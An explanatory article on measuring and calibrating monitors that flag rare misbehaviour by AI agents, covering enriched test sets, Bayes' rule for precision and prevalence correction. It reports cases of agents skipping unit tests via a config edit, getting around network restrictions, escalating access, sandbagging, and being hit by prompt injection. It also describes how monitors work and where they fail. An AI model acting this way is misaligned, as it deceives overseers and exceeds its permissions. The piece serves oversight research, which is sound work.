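# Calibrating monitors for rare misbehaviour when test sets contain extra positives

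## What does a monitor for rare misbehaviour do, and why is it tested on enriched data?

A monitor is a classifier that reads the activity of an AI agent and flags possible misbehaviour for review. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. At each step it reads everything that has happened so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is an instruction to another program, such as a command line or a mail client. It reads that program's output before the next step. Agents produce far more activity than people can check by hand, so the companies that run them have a monitor read it first.

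Serious misbehaviour may occur in only one task out of ten thousand, so a test set with the same proportions would contain almost none for the monitor to detect. Testers therefore create an enriched test set by adding misbehaviour, often until it makes up half of the cases. Some of the resulting figures apply only to the test set, so they have to be corrected to estimate how the monitor will perform in deployment.

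### What a monitor reads and returns

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a coding agent that was asked to make all the unit tests of a half-finished program pass (unit tests are short programs that check whether code works). The agent left the program unfinished. It wrote in its reasoning that it could skip every test, then added a few lines to a configuration file to do so, and no test failed even though the program still did not work. To find such cases during training, OpenAI prompted another language model, GPT-4o, to read the agent's reasoning, actions and final outputs. OpenAI reports that this monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. A monitor can also be a model fine-tuned for the task, or a probe, which is a small classifier that works on the agent's internal activations.

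*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by which part of the record it receives, when it gives a score, and how it computes that score. In the paper, scores run from 1 (not suspicious) to 10, and each is the average of several answers from the same model. The monitor raises a flag when a score reaches a threshold the operator has chosen.

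Monitors differ in how much of the record they see. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests monitors on models that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. The monitor reads every message, tool call and tool result in the episode, though in one condition the experimenters remove the agent's reasoning. The classifier described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sees only the user's messages and the coding agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. How much a monitor loses by seeing less depends on the misbehaviour. METR (2025), which evaluates advanced AI models, found that access to the agent's reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) but made little difference for cheating, which usually leaves traces in the code.

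What happens after a flag depends on when the monitor runs. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers offline monitoring, in which the monitor reads the record after the agent has acted. Human reviewers then examine what it flags, judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. In its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a pipeline of this type for monitoring its own staff's use of the model. Further automatic filters reduce the number of flags, and researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week. The auto mode classifier runs before each action and can block it. The agent then usually finds a safer way to proceed, and according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the user takes over approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a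 session. A false alarm in auto mode makes the agent try again, while one in offline monitoring takes up a researcher's time, so an error rate that is acceptable in auto mode can be too high for offline monitoring.

### The unit that the monitor scores

Evaluators have to decide what counts as one case before they can count a monitor's hits and errors. A case could be a single tool call, a turn (one message by the agent, with any tool calls it contains) or a trajectory (the full record of one task, with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results). Error rates for different units are different quantities, even for the same monitor and data.

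In auto mode, a mistaken block can be much more likely over a whole task than on a single call. Anthropic found that the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless tool calls. If 100 harmless calls in one task reach the classifier and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistaken block is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33%. Real errors probably cluster, since a classifier that misreads a session may wrongly block several calls in it. The true figure would then be lower, but usually still well above 0.4%.

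Misbehaviour is also less frequent per call than per trajectory. If every trajectory has 100 calls and one trajectory in 10,000 contains a single bad call, then one call in a million is bad. The share of misbehaviour that the monitor catches can change with the unit as well, because a trajectory with five bad calls gives the monitor five chances to flag it.

Pramod and colleagues point out that scoring whole trajectories gives credit for a flag even if the monitor raised it before the agent had done anything wrong or after the harm was complete. They therefore also count how often the first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the execution of the harmful goal. The flag's position matters less in offline review, where a person will read the record anyway. All rates below are per trajectory unless otherwise stated.

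### The two-by-two table

A trajectory is positive if it contains the misbehaviour the monitor is meant to detect, and benign otherwise. For example, a company might test its monitor on 500 positive and 500 benign trajectories. The following table shows the results if the monitor flags 450 of the positive trajectories and 5 of the benign ones.

| | Positive | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 (true positives, TP) | 5 (false positives, FP) | 455 |
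| Not flagged | 50 (false negatives, FN) | 495 (true negatives, TN) | 545 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | share of all trajectories that are positive | (TP + FN) / all | 50% |
| Sensitivity (recall, true positive rate) | share of positives that the monitor flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
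| False positive rate | share of benign trajectories that the monitor flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Specificity | share of benign trajectories that the monitor leaves alone | TN / (FP + TN) | 99% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of flagged trajectories that are positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 98.9% |

Publications on monitors often report the share of positives that the monitor misses, which is one minus sensitivity, or 10% here. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) call this the miss rate in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, and Anthropic calls it the false-negative rate.

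Sensitivity uses only the column of positives, and the false positive rate and specificity use only the column of benign trajectories. Precision uses both columns, so it depends on how many cases of each kind the tester included. With 5,000 benign trajectories instead of 500, the same monitor would raise about 50 false alarms, and its precision would be 450 out of 500, or 90%. In deployment, where benign trajectories outnumber positives by thousands to one, precision is far lower. Pramod and colleagues avoid the F1 score, a common summary measure that combines precision with sensitivity, because misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark.

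A false positive rate of 1% means that the monitor flags 1% of negatives, but it is easily confused with the share of flags that are false. In a balanced test set the confusion goes unnoticed because the two numbers are nearly equal, with 5 of the 455 flags (1.1%) being false. They diverge as soon as the mix of positives and negatives changes.

### Thresholds and the ROC curve

The counts of 450 and 5 come from one threshold. If the company lowered it, the monitor might flag 475 of the positives but also 25 of the benign trajectories, for a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Each such pair of rates is an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the point where the monitor flags nothing and both rates are 0% to the point where the monitor flags everything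 and both are 100%. Each rate is calculated from only one column of the table, so the curve does not depend on the proportion of positives in the test set.

The area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen benign case, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect monitor has an AUC of 1. On prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads, Pramod and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.99 for monitors that judge the agent's actions and only 0.52 for monitors that judge the content of the conversation.

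A monitor can have a high AUC and still be weak, because the area includes false positive rates that no operator would accept. METR's best monitors reached AUCs of 0.96 for cheating and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught between 80% and 90% of positives, and METR sees considerable room for improvement where reviewers can tolerate very few false alarms. Many testers therefore fix the false positive rate and report the sensitivity at that rate. Pramod and colleagues allow up to 10%. *It's Just a Small Weapon* allows 2% and sets the threshold using 187 honest episodes from one coding benchmark and 596 from another, so the threshold depends on about 4 and 12 flagged episodes, respectively. Limits of this size are better suited to comparing monitors than to deployments with heavy traffic.

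### Why a random sample of traffic is not enough

Suppose the company now runs its monitor on 1,000,000 trajectories a day, with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000. Published figures show that this prevalence is realistic for some kinds of misbehaviour. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the report a developer publishes with a model), Anthropic writes that its offline monitoring found attempts to circumvent restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). In about 0.01% of training episodes, the model got around network restrictions to download material that let it shortcut its task, and it tried to in about 0.05%. A broader category, in which the model escalated its own access after being blocked, came to about 0.2%. These are rates of detected behaviour, so the true rates may be higher. They also show how much prevalence depends on what the monitor's designers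 count.

To test the monitor, people can label a set of trajectories and compare their labels with the monitor's flags. If the trajectories are drawn at random, a sample of 10,000 contains one positive on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, and a sample with no positives gives no information about sensitivity. With exactly one positive, the measured sensitivity can only be 0% or 100%.

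A larger sample would help. Five days of traffic contain about 500 positives, but finding them would mean labelling all 5 million trajectories. Anthropic's researchers read 50 a week, and at that rate even the sample of 10,000 would take almost four years. Labelling only the trajectories that the monitor flags would take less work, but it would find only positives that the monitor had caught, so the measured sensitivity would be 100% however many the monitor had missed.

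Enrichment avoids the problem because sensitivity and the false positive rate are calculated from separate columns of the table. The company can measure sensitivity on positives collected from any source, and the false positive rate on a separate set of benign trajectories. This assumes that the cases in each column resemble those in deployment, which is often doubtful for artificial positives.

### Where the added positives come from

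Recorded incidents are the most authentic positives and the hardest to get. For auto mode, Anthropic assembled 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the agent permission or somebody had flagged the action afterwards. The number is small because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and somebody has to notice and label it. METR searched its existing evaluation runs for suspiciously high scores and for words such as "exploit" and "hack", then reviewed the candidates by hand and found 103 unprompted cases of cheating. Collections like these leave out any misbehaviour that people or searches missed.

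Staged tasks produce more positives by giving the agent an opportunity or a reason to misbehave. Anthropic, for example, has asked models to forward an email that does not exist, to see whether they would report the problem or invent an email and send it. *RH-Detect* (2026) lists several environments that elicit verifiable exploits in coding and tool use. Staged tasks are attractive because their design largely determines how each episode should be labelled. *It's Just a Small Weapon* uses two benchmarks of staged tasks to obtain 1,286 cheating episodes for its monitors to score.

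Experimenters can also instruct a model to misbehave. METR did this for sandbagging because it had found no natural examples, and its dataset contains 1,505 runs with prompted behaviour. The models often wrote in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task, which would have revealed the misbehaviour to any monitor. METR had another model delete these remarks, and applied the same editing to the reasoning from all the other runs so that the edits would not identify the positives.

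A language model may write an entire synthetic transcript. Pramod and colleagues started from 582 harmful requests, each split into innocuous-looking parts, and had one model produce both the agent's messages and its tools' output. For a further test of auto mode, Anthropic generated 1,000 attempts to send confidential data to outsiders. Such transcripts are easy to produce and can cover attacks nobody has yet seen in practice.

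### Where the benign cases come from

Ordinary traffic is a good source of benign cases because misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic measured auto mode's false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. If one call in 10,000 were dangerous, counting them all as benign would barely change the result. Assuming that unreviewed cases are benign fails where misbehaviour is common. METR's dataset includes 8,229 runs that it presumes to be benign but did not review, and it estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect monitor would flag that 6% and so appear to have a 6% false positive rate. METR therefore reports its monitoring results only on runs that people had reviewed, 1,014 of them benign.

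Other testers build benign cases to match the positives. Yang and colleagues pair each of their 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a benign response to the same kind of task. Pramod and colleagues cut harmful transcripts off at the point where the agent commits to the harm and continue them with a refusal. A monitor that reacts to the topic will flag both versions and fail to tell them apart. Matched cases are a stricter test of whether the monitor recognises misbehaviour, but a false positive rate measured on them does not apply to ordinary traffic, where few harmless tasks look so suspicious.

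An enriched test set can't be used to estimate how common misbehaviour is in deployment, whatever its sources, so that rate has to be estimated from other data. METR warns that the share of positive labels in its dataset is not a meaningful measure of the base rate, because the share depends on which tasks drew attention and which runs people chose to review.

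## What precision will the monitor have at deployment prevalence?

On its balanced test set, the company's monitor had a precision of 98.9%. In deployment, where one trajectory in 10,000 is positive, the same monitor at the same threshold has a precision of about 0.9%, so reviewers find one real case in every 112 flags. The company can calculate this precision in advance from the monitor's sensitivity, its false positive rate and the prevalence in deployment.

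### Bayes' rule for precision

Out of N trajectories, prevalence × N are positive, and the monitor flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other (1 − prevalence) × N are benign, and the monitor flags a share of them equal to its false positive rate. Dividing the flagged positives by all flags cancels N and leaves a form of Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

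precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The company's 1,000,000 daily trajectories include 100 positives and 999,900 benign ones. At a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor flags 90 of the positives and 9,999 of the benign trajectories. Its precision is therefore 90 / 10,089, or about 0.9%. This assumes that both rates are the same in deployment as in the test, which is not always true.

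The rule is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to odds of 1 to 9,999. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a trajectory is positive before anyone knows the monitor's result, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. When the monitor flags a trajectory, the posterior odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. For the company's monitor this ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so a flag is 90 times as probable for a positive trajectory as for a benign one. In the balanced test set the prior odds are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds are 90 to 1, which is a precision of 90/91, or 98.9%. In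 deployment the likelihood ratio is the same but the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds are 90 to 9,999, which is a precision of 0.9%.

The odds form can also be used to correct a published precision when the publication gives neither the monitor's true positive rate nor its false positive rate. Suppose a monitor has a precision of 80% on a test set in which 20% of cases are positive. The posterior odds are 4 to 1 and the prior odds are 1 to 4, so the likelihood ratio is 16. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the posterior odds are 16 to 9,999, and the precision is 0.16%.

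A monitor with a likelihood ratio close to 1 is almost useless, even if its sensitivity is high. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of 847 text patterns on the actions of coding agents. It flagged 86.1% of the harmful trajectories, but also 77.8% of the clean ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.1, so a flagged trajectory is hardly more likely to be harmful than one picked at random.

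The absence of a flag also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of positives the monitor misses divided by the share of benign trajectories it doesn't flag. For the company's monitor this is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1. An unflagged trajectory therefore has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being positive, compared with 1 in 10,000 before monitoring. The monitor still misses ten positives a day, spread over almost 990,000 unflagged trajectories.

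When positives are rare, precision is roughly proportional to prevalence. The company's monitor would have a precision of 0.09% at a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, 8.3% at 1 in 1,000, and 15% at 0.2%, the highest of the detected rates quoted earlier for Claude Mythos Preview. Prevalence is usually the least certain of the three numbers that determine precision, so it makes sense to calculate precision for a range of plausible prevalences.

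### Sensitivity and the false positive rate

A developer could improve the monitor by catching more of the positives or by raising fewer false alarms. The table shows how different changes would affect the company's daily flags.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
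| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% barely changes precision, because the likelihood ratio only rises from 90 to 100. The false positive rate can fall by a factor of ten or a hundred, which raises the likelihood ratio by the same factor. A tenfold cut raises precision about ninefold, or about fivefold if sensitivity also drops to 50%. But the monitor with 50% sensitivity would miss 50 positives a day instead of 10, so precision can't be the only criterion for choosing between monitors.

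For at least half of a monitor's flags to be correct, its false positive rate must be no higher than about the prevalence of misbehaviour. This limit applies however sensitive the monitor is, because sensitivity cannot exceed 100% and so the likelihood ratio of a flag cannot exceed 1 divided by the false positive rate. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the monitor can raise at most about one false alarm per 10,000 benign trajectories.

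In computer security, this argument goes back to Axelsson's *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). An intrusion detection system watches computer activity for signs of an attack, and like an agent monitor it looks for rare events in a large volume of ordinary activity. The base-rate fallacy is the tendency to ignore how rare something is when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the test wrongly flags about 100 healthy people for every sick person it correctly identifies.

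Axelsson applies the calculation to intrusion detection and concludes that, under reasonable assumptions about how rare attacks are, the false alarm rate is the factor that limits a system's performance. An earlier version of the article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), adds that this contradicts what people had previously thought. His "Bayesian detection rate", the probability of an intrusion given an alarm, is precision.

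### Reweighting the benign test cases

Testers can make the same correction by weighting each benign test case. The weight is the number of benign trajectories per positive in deployment, divided by the same ratio in the test set. For the company, it is 9,999 / 1. The 5 false positives in the test then count as 49,995, and precision is 450 / (450 + 49,995), which is again 0.9%.

Reweighting is convenient when testers want to correct precision at many thresholds at once. A precision-recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (recall) for every threshold. Unlike the ROC curve, it depends on the proportion of positives in the test set. Random scoring gives a precision of about 50% at every threshold if half the cases are positive, but about 0.01% if the prevalence is 1 in 10,000. Reweighting corrects the precision at each point on the curve and leaves the sensitivity unchanged.

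Moving from the test set to deployment can change how two thresholds compare. The company's original threshold had a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the lower one had 95% and 5%. On the test set their precisions are 98.9% and 95.0%, so the lower threshold seems to catch more misbehaviour with only a small loss of precision. In deployment their precisions are 0.9% and 0.19%, and the lower threshold produces about 40,000 more false alarms a day and five more true alarms.

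Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, used this method to compare alarms across two hospital datasets. Their system predicts every five minutes whether an intensive-care patient's circulation will fail within the next eight hours. They developed it on data from a hospital in Bern, where 3.1% of the time points were positive, and then tested it on MIMIC-III, a public dataset in which 1.8% were. To compare precision at equal prevalence, they multiplied the number of false alarms in MIMIC-III by

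s = (1 / prevalence in Bern − 1) / (1 / prevalence in MIMIC-III − 1)

Each bracket is the number of negatives per positive. With the two percentages above, s is 31.3 / 54.6, or about 0.57. It is below 1 because MIMIC-III has the lower prevalence. If a threshold gave 30 true and 70 false alarms on MIMIC-III, multiplying the false alarms by s would reduce them to about 40. The corrected precision would then be 30 / (30 + 40), or 43% instead of 30%. Without the correction, the system would have seemed less precise on MIMIC-III partly because circulatory failure was less common there.

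Hyland and colleagues needed a different prevalence for the alarms clinicians would receive, because the system stays silent for 30 minutes after each alarm, so the number of alarms is not proportional to the number of positive time points. They ran an alarm system with random scores and the same silencing rule on both datasets, and used the area under its precision-recall curve as the prevalence of events in the formula for s. Agent monitors that score every tool call but raise only one alarm per task have a similar problem, because the prevalence has to refer to the same unit as the alarms.

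Reweighting adds no information. The company's 49,995 weighted false alarms still come from only five trajectories, and the estimated precision would have been 1.1% with four or 0.7% with six.

### A measured comparison of corrected and uncorrected precision

Researchers can rarely check the correction against reality, because they would have to find out whether each flag in deployment was right. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) describes a case in finance where this was possible. Its detector searches the price of a stock-index future for sudden moves that mark an economic announcement, such as new inflation figures. Official calendars record when the announcements took place, so the researchers could classify every detection as real or false. They ran the detector on three sets of dates that differed in how often an announcement occurred.

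| Dates searched | Number of time windows | Share with an announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 140 | 100% | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 200 | 82% | 91.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 18.3% |

The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on the Federal Reserve meetings and first Fridays, but it was 18.3% on the remaining dates. Using the first figure as an estimate of the second would have been 422% too high. The estimate from Bayes' rule was 17.7%, which was 3.3% too low.

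The test was easier than a real forecast, though, because Huang and colleagues used the sensitivity measured on the same low-prevalence dates, about 66%, and derived the false positive rate of 36.1% mathematically from the detector's acceptance rule. An operator who has only test data would have to use the sensitivity from that data too. With the 90% measured on the Federal Reserve dates, the formula gives a precision of about 23%, which is too high by roughly a quarter but still much closer than 95.5%.

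The Federal Reserve dates also show how uninformative an extremely enriched test set can be. Every window contained an announcement, so the detector could not raise a false alarm. A detector that accepted every window would also have had 100% precision. A test set with few benign cases gives a very poor estimate of the false positive rate, which affects precision at low prevalence more than sensitivity does.

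### Agent monitors at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000

The best-performing monitor in Felicia and colleagues' main comparison is a prompted GPT-4.1-mini that judges each step of a coding agent. On 108 harmful and 108 clean trajectories, it had a sensitivity of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. Felicia and colleagues apply Bayes' rule to these rates and obtain a precision of 60% at a prevalence of 8.1%, the share of harmful trajectories in their larger test collection. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the same calculation gives a precision of 0.17%, and the company would receive about 95 true and 56,000 false alarms a day.

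Felicia and colleagues describe a prevalence of 8.1% as realistic and even conservative, because other sources report higher failure rates, including 62.5–82.2% on AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures how harmful agents are. Those rates come from agents under test and are a poor guide to prevalence in ordinary traffic. A precision of 0.60 is a correct projection for an environment where 8.1% of trajectories are harmful, but the detected rates that Anthropic has published are far below 8.1%.

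Felicia and colleagues also tried o4-mini, another OpenAI model, as the monitor. It caught fewer of the harmful trajectories, 88%, but flagged only 0.9% of the clean ones. On a balanced test set, its precision is slightly higher than GPT-4.1-mini's, at 99.0% against 94.5%. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, its precision is 0.97%, more than five times that of GPT-4.1-mini. The size of this advantage is very uncertain because o4-mini raised one false alarm and GPT-4.1-mini raised six.

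Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of safety violations in code. On test cases of the same kind in AutoMonitor-Bench, it had a miss rate of 0.00 and a false positive rate of 0.03. Its precision would be 97% if half of the cases were positive, but 0.33% if 1 in 10,000 were, which means about 300 false alarms for every true one. These error rates apply only to the type of misbehaviour in the training data, since the fine-tuned model missed 86% of the coding cases in which a model exploited loopholes in its task.

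The following table compares these monitors. It treats each test case as one trajectory, though the cases in AutoMonitor-Bench are often single responses.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 50% prevalence | Precision at 1 in 10,000 | False alarms per true alarm at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's monitor (running example) | 90% | 1% | 90 | 98.9% | 0.89% | 111 |
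| o4-mini | 88% | 0.9% | 98 | 99.0% | 0.97% | 102 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B | 100% | 3% | 33 | 97.1% | 0.33% | 300 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 94.5% | 0.17% | 587 |
| Filter of 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.011% | about 9,000 |

On a balanced test set, the first four monitors differ in precision by less than five percentage points, but in deployment the best of them is almost six times as precise as the worst. All four would still send reviewers at least a hundred false alarms for each real case.

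### Why accuracy is misleading

Accuracy is the share of all trajectories that a monitor classifies correctly. For the company's monitor it is 94.5% on the test set and 99.0% in deployment. It is higher in deployment only because nearly all trajectories there are benign, which makes accuracy almost the same as specificity. A monitor that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.99% in deployment.

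A different weakness of accuracy on a balanced test set is that it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared a single model for detecting AI-generated images with an ensemble that combined its scores with those of other models. On 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic faces, both made 106 errors, for an accuracy of 94.7%. The single model missed 99 synthetic faces and raised 7 false alarms, while the ensemble missed 40 and raised 66.

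If 1% of images were synthetic, the single model would have a precision of 0.57 and the ensemble 0.13. At 0.1%, the figures would be 0.11 and 0.014. Part of the gap comes from using a threshold of 0.5 for both. A stricter threshold for the ensemble would reduce its false alarms but miss more synthetic images. The rates themselves may also be too favourable, because Singh and colleagues found that the real and synthetic images had different compression settings, which a detector could exploit. Despite these caveats, two detectors with the same number of errors can differ more than fourfold in precision once positives are rare.

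### What AUROC leaves out

The AUROC needs no correction for prevalence, but it equals the average sensitivity over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Rates above 5% make up 95% of that average, even though a rate of 5% would already give the company 50,000 false alarms a day. If reviewers could handle 1,000 false alarms a day, only rates up to 0.1% would be usable, and sensitivity in that range could contribute at most 0.001 to the AUROC.

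Two monitors with the same AUROC can have very different precision at a low false positive rate. Suppose monitor A scores 98% of positives above every benign trajectory and the other 2% as if they were benign, while monitor B scores every positive like the highest-scoring 2% of benign trajectories. Both have an AUROC of 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, A catches 98% of positives, but B catches only 5%, because the top 0.1% of benign trajectories is one-twentieth of the top 2%. With 100 positives a day, A would catch 98 at a precision of 8.9%, and B would catch 5 at a precision of 0.5%.

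We can't tell from a high AUROC alone which of these monitors a real one resembles. Anthropic, for example, reports AUROCs above 99% for simple probes on "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. That is strong evidence that the probes can separate positives from negatives, but it does not determine how many positives they would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

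The area under the precision-recall curve puts more emphasis on false alarms than AUROC does. In the intensive-care study, the main model looks only modestly better than a simple baseline on AUROC (94.0% versus 88.3%), but the gap in area under the precision-recall curve is larger (46.7% versus 25.4%). Hyland and colleagues consider this measure more informative for rare events. However, it depends on prevalence, so a value from an enriched test set needs reweighting before it applies to deployment. Even then, it averages over many thresholds, while an operator runs the monitor at only one.

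The most useful result for estimating precision is therefore the sensitivity at a few low false positive rates, such as 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. A ROC curve can show these if its horizontal axis is logarithmic, which gives the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much space as the range from 10% to 100%. Each point on the curve gives the two rates that Bayes' rule requires, whereas an AUROC cannot be converted into a precision.

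## How should the monitor's scores be turned into probabilities?

The company used Bayes' rule to calculate a single precision for all its flags, about 0.9%. But a trajectory that scores far above the threshold is more likely to be positive than one that barely reaches it. To find out how likely each trajectory is to be positive, the company has to convert each score into a probability.

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often trajectories with each score are positive, so that a fifth of the trajectories scored 0.2 are positive. Calibration depends on the population, so a monitor calibrated on a balanced test set gives scores that are far too high in deployment, where positives are much rarer.

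### Correcting a calibrated score for prevalence

The odds form of Bayes' rule works for scores as well as for flags. The likelihood ratio of a score is how much more probable that score is for a positive trajectory than for a benign one. For a trajectory with a given score:

odds on the test set = test prior odds × likelihood ratio

odds in deployment = deployment prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the likelihood ratio is the same in both places, dividing the second line by the first removes it:

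odds in deployment = odds on the test set × (deployment prior odds / test prior odds)

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), so:

logit(corrected score) = logit(score) + logit(deployment prevalence) − logit(test prevalence)

The last two terms are the same for every trajectory. For the company they come to −9.2, because the logit of 0.0001 is −9.2 and the logit of 0.5 is 0. A trajectory with a score of 0.99 has a logit of 4.6. The correction lowers this to −4.6, a probability of about 0.01. The odds of misbehaviour change from 99 to 1 into 99 to 9,999.

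| Calibrated score on a balanced test set | Probability at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 0.98% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |
| 0.99999 | 91% |

Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 both mean near-certainty on the test set, but in deployment a trajectory scored 0.999 is nine times as likely to be positive as one scored 0.99. The company can't check whether such high scores are accurate, because only one in 1,000 trajectories with a calibrated score of 0.999 is benign, and the whole test set contains 1,000 trajectories.

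Social scientists and epidemiologists used this correction long before anyone monitored AI agents. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss wars, which are rare among all possible pairs of countries. Their example dataset has 303,814 entries, one for each pair of countries in each year, and only 1,042 of them are at war. They recommend collecting all the wars but only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, which produces an enriched dataset. Researchers then fit a logistic regression, a model in which the logit of the probability is a weighted sum of the input variables plus a constant called the intercept. Enrichment distorts only the intercept, so King and Zeng subtract

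ln[((1 − τ) / τ) × (ȳ / (1 − ȳ))]

from it, where τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. This expression equals logit(ȳ) − logit(τ), so subtracting it gives the same shift as above. King and Zeng don't claim the idea as their own. They report that epidemiologists usually credit it to a 1979 article by Prentice and Pyke, and econometricians to a 1977 article by Manski and Lerman.

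The correction also works for classifiers other than logistic regression. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves a general theorem for how a probability changes when the base rate does. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a version for any number of classes, which multiplies the probability of each class by its new prevalence divided by its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Saerens and colleagues tested it on a neural network trained on artificial data with two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the test cases, correcting for the true prevalence raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. They are better known for a way to estimate the new prevalence when it is unknown.

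### What the correction assumes

All three derivations assume that only the proportions of positive and benign cases change between the test set and deployment. Within each class, the cases in deployment have to resemble those in the test set. Saerens and colleagues point out that this holds if researchers choose cases only by their class.

This rule is easy to break by accident. King and Zeng describe a study that compares all the liver cancer patients in a local hospital with a random sample of Americans without liver cancer. The two groups differ in more than the disease, because the patients also sought medical care, found the right specialist and took the right tests. A test set that combines staged misbehaviour with ordinary traffic has the same flaw. If the monitor responds partly to signs that a task is staged, a high score will have a smaller likelihood ratio in deployment than on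 the test set, and the corrected probability will be too high.

The correction can help reveal such problems. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines predictions of whether an agent will succeed, made before it finishes its task. It shifts the logits to account for each agent's actual success rate, then measures the remaining gap between confidence and results. If that gap is large, a different success rate does not fully explain the miscalibration. An operator with enough labelled cases from deployment could check a monitor in the same way.

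### Calibrating the raw scores

Elkan stresses that his theorem is about true probabilities, which many classifiers don't produce. His example is naive Bayes, which treats every feature of a case as independent evidence. Its scores are usually too close to 0 or 1, although it tends to rank cases correctly.

Guard models, which check prompts and responses for harmful content, have similar problems. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the ten existing guard models it lists have expected calibration errors averaging about 10 to 26 percentage points across seven benchmarks. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the scores in a range and the share of cases in that range that are positive. Suppose a monitor gives a score of 0.99 to trajectories of which only 89% are positive on a balanced test set, a gap of ten percentage points. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, the corrected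 score would be 0.98%, about twelve times the true probability of 0.08%.

Testers therefore calibrate the scores on labelled cases that the monitor did not see in training. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the score as its only input:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

Platt scaling fits a slope a and an intercept b, and the prevalence correction is then added to b. It needs little data because it estimates only two numbers, but it assumes that the relationship between score and probability follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve.

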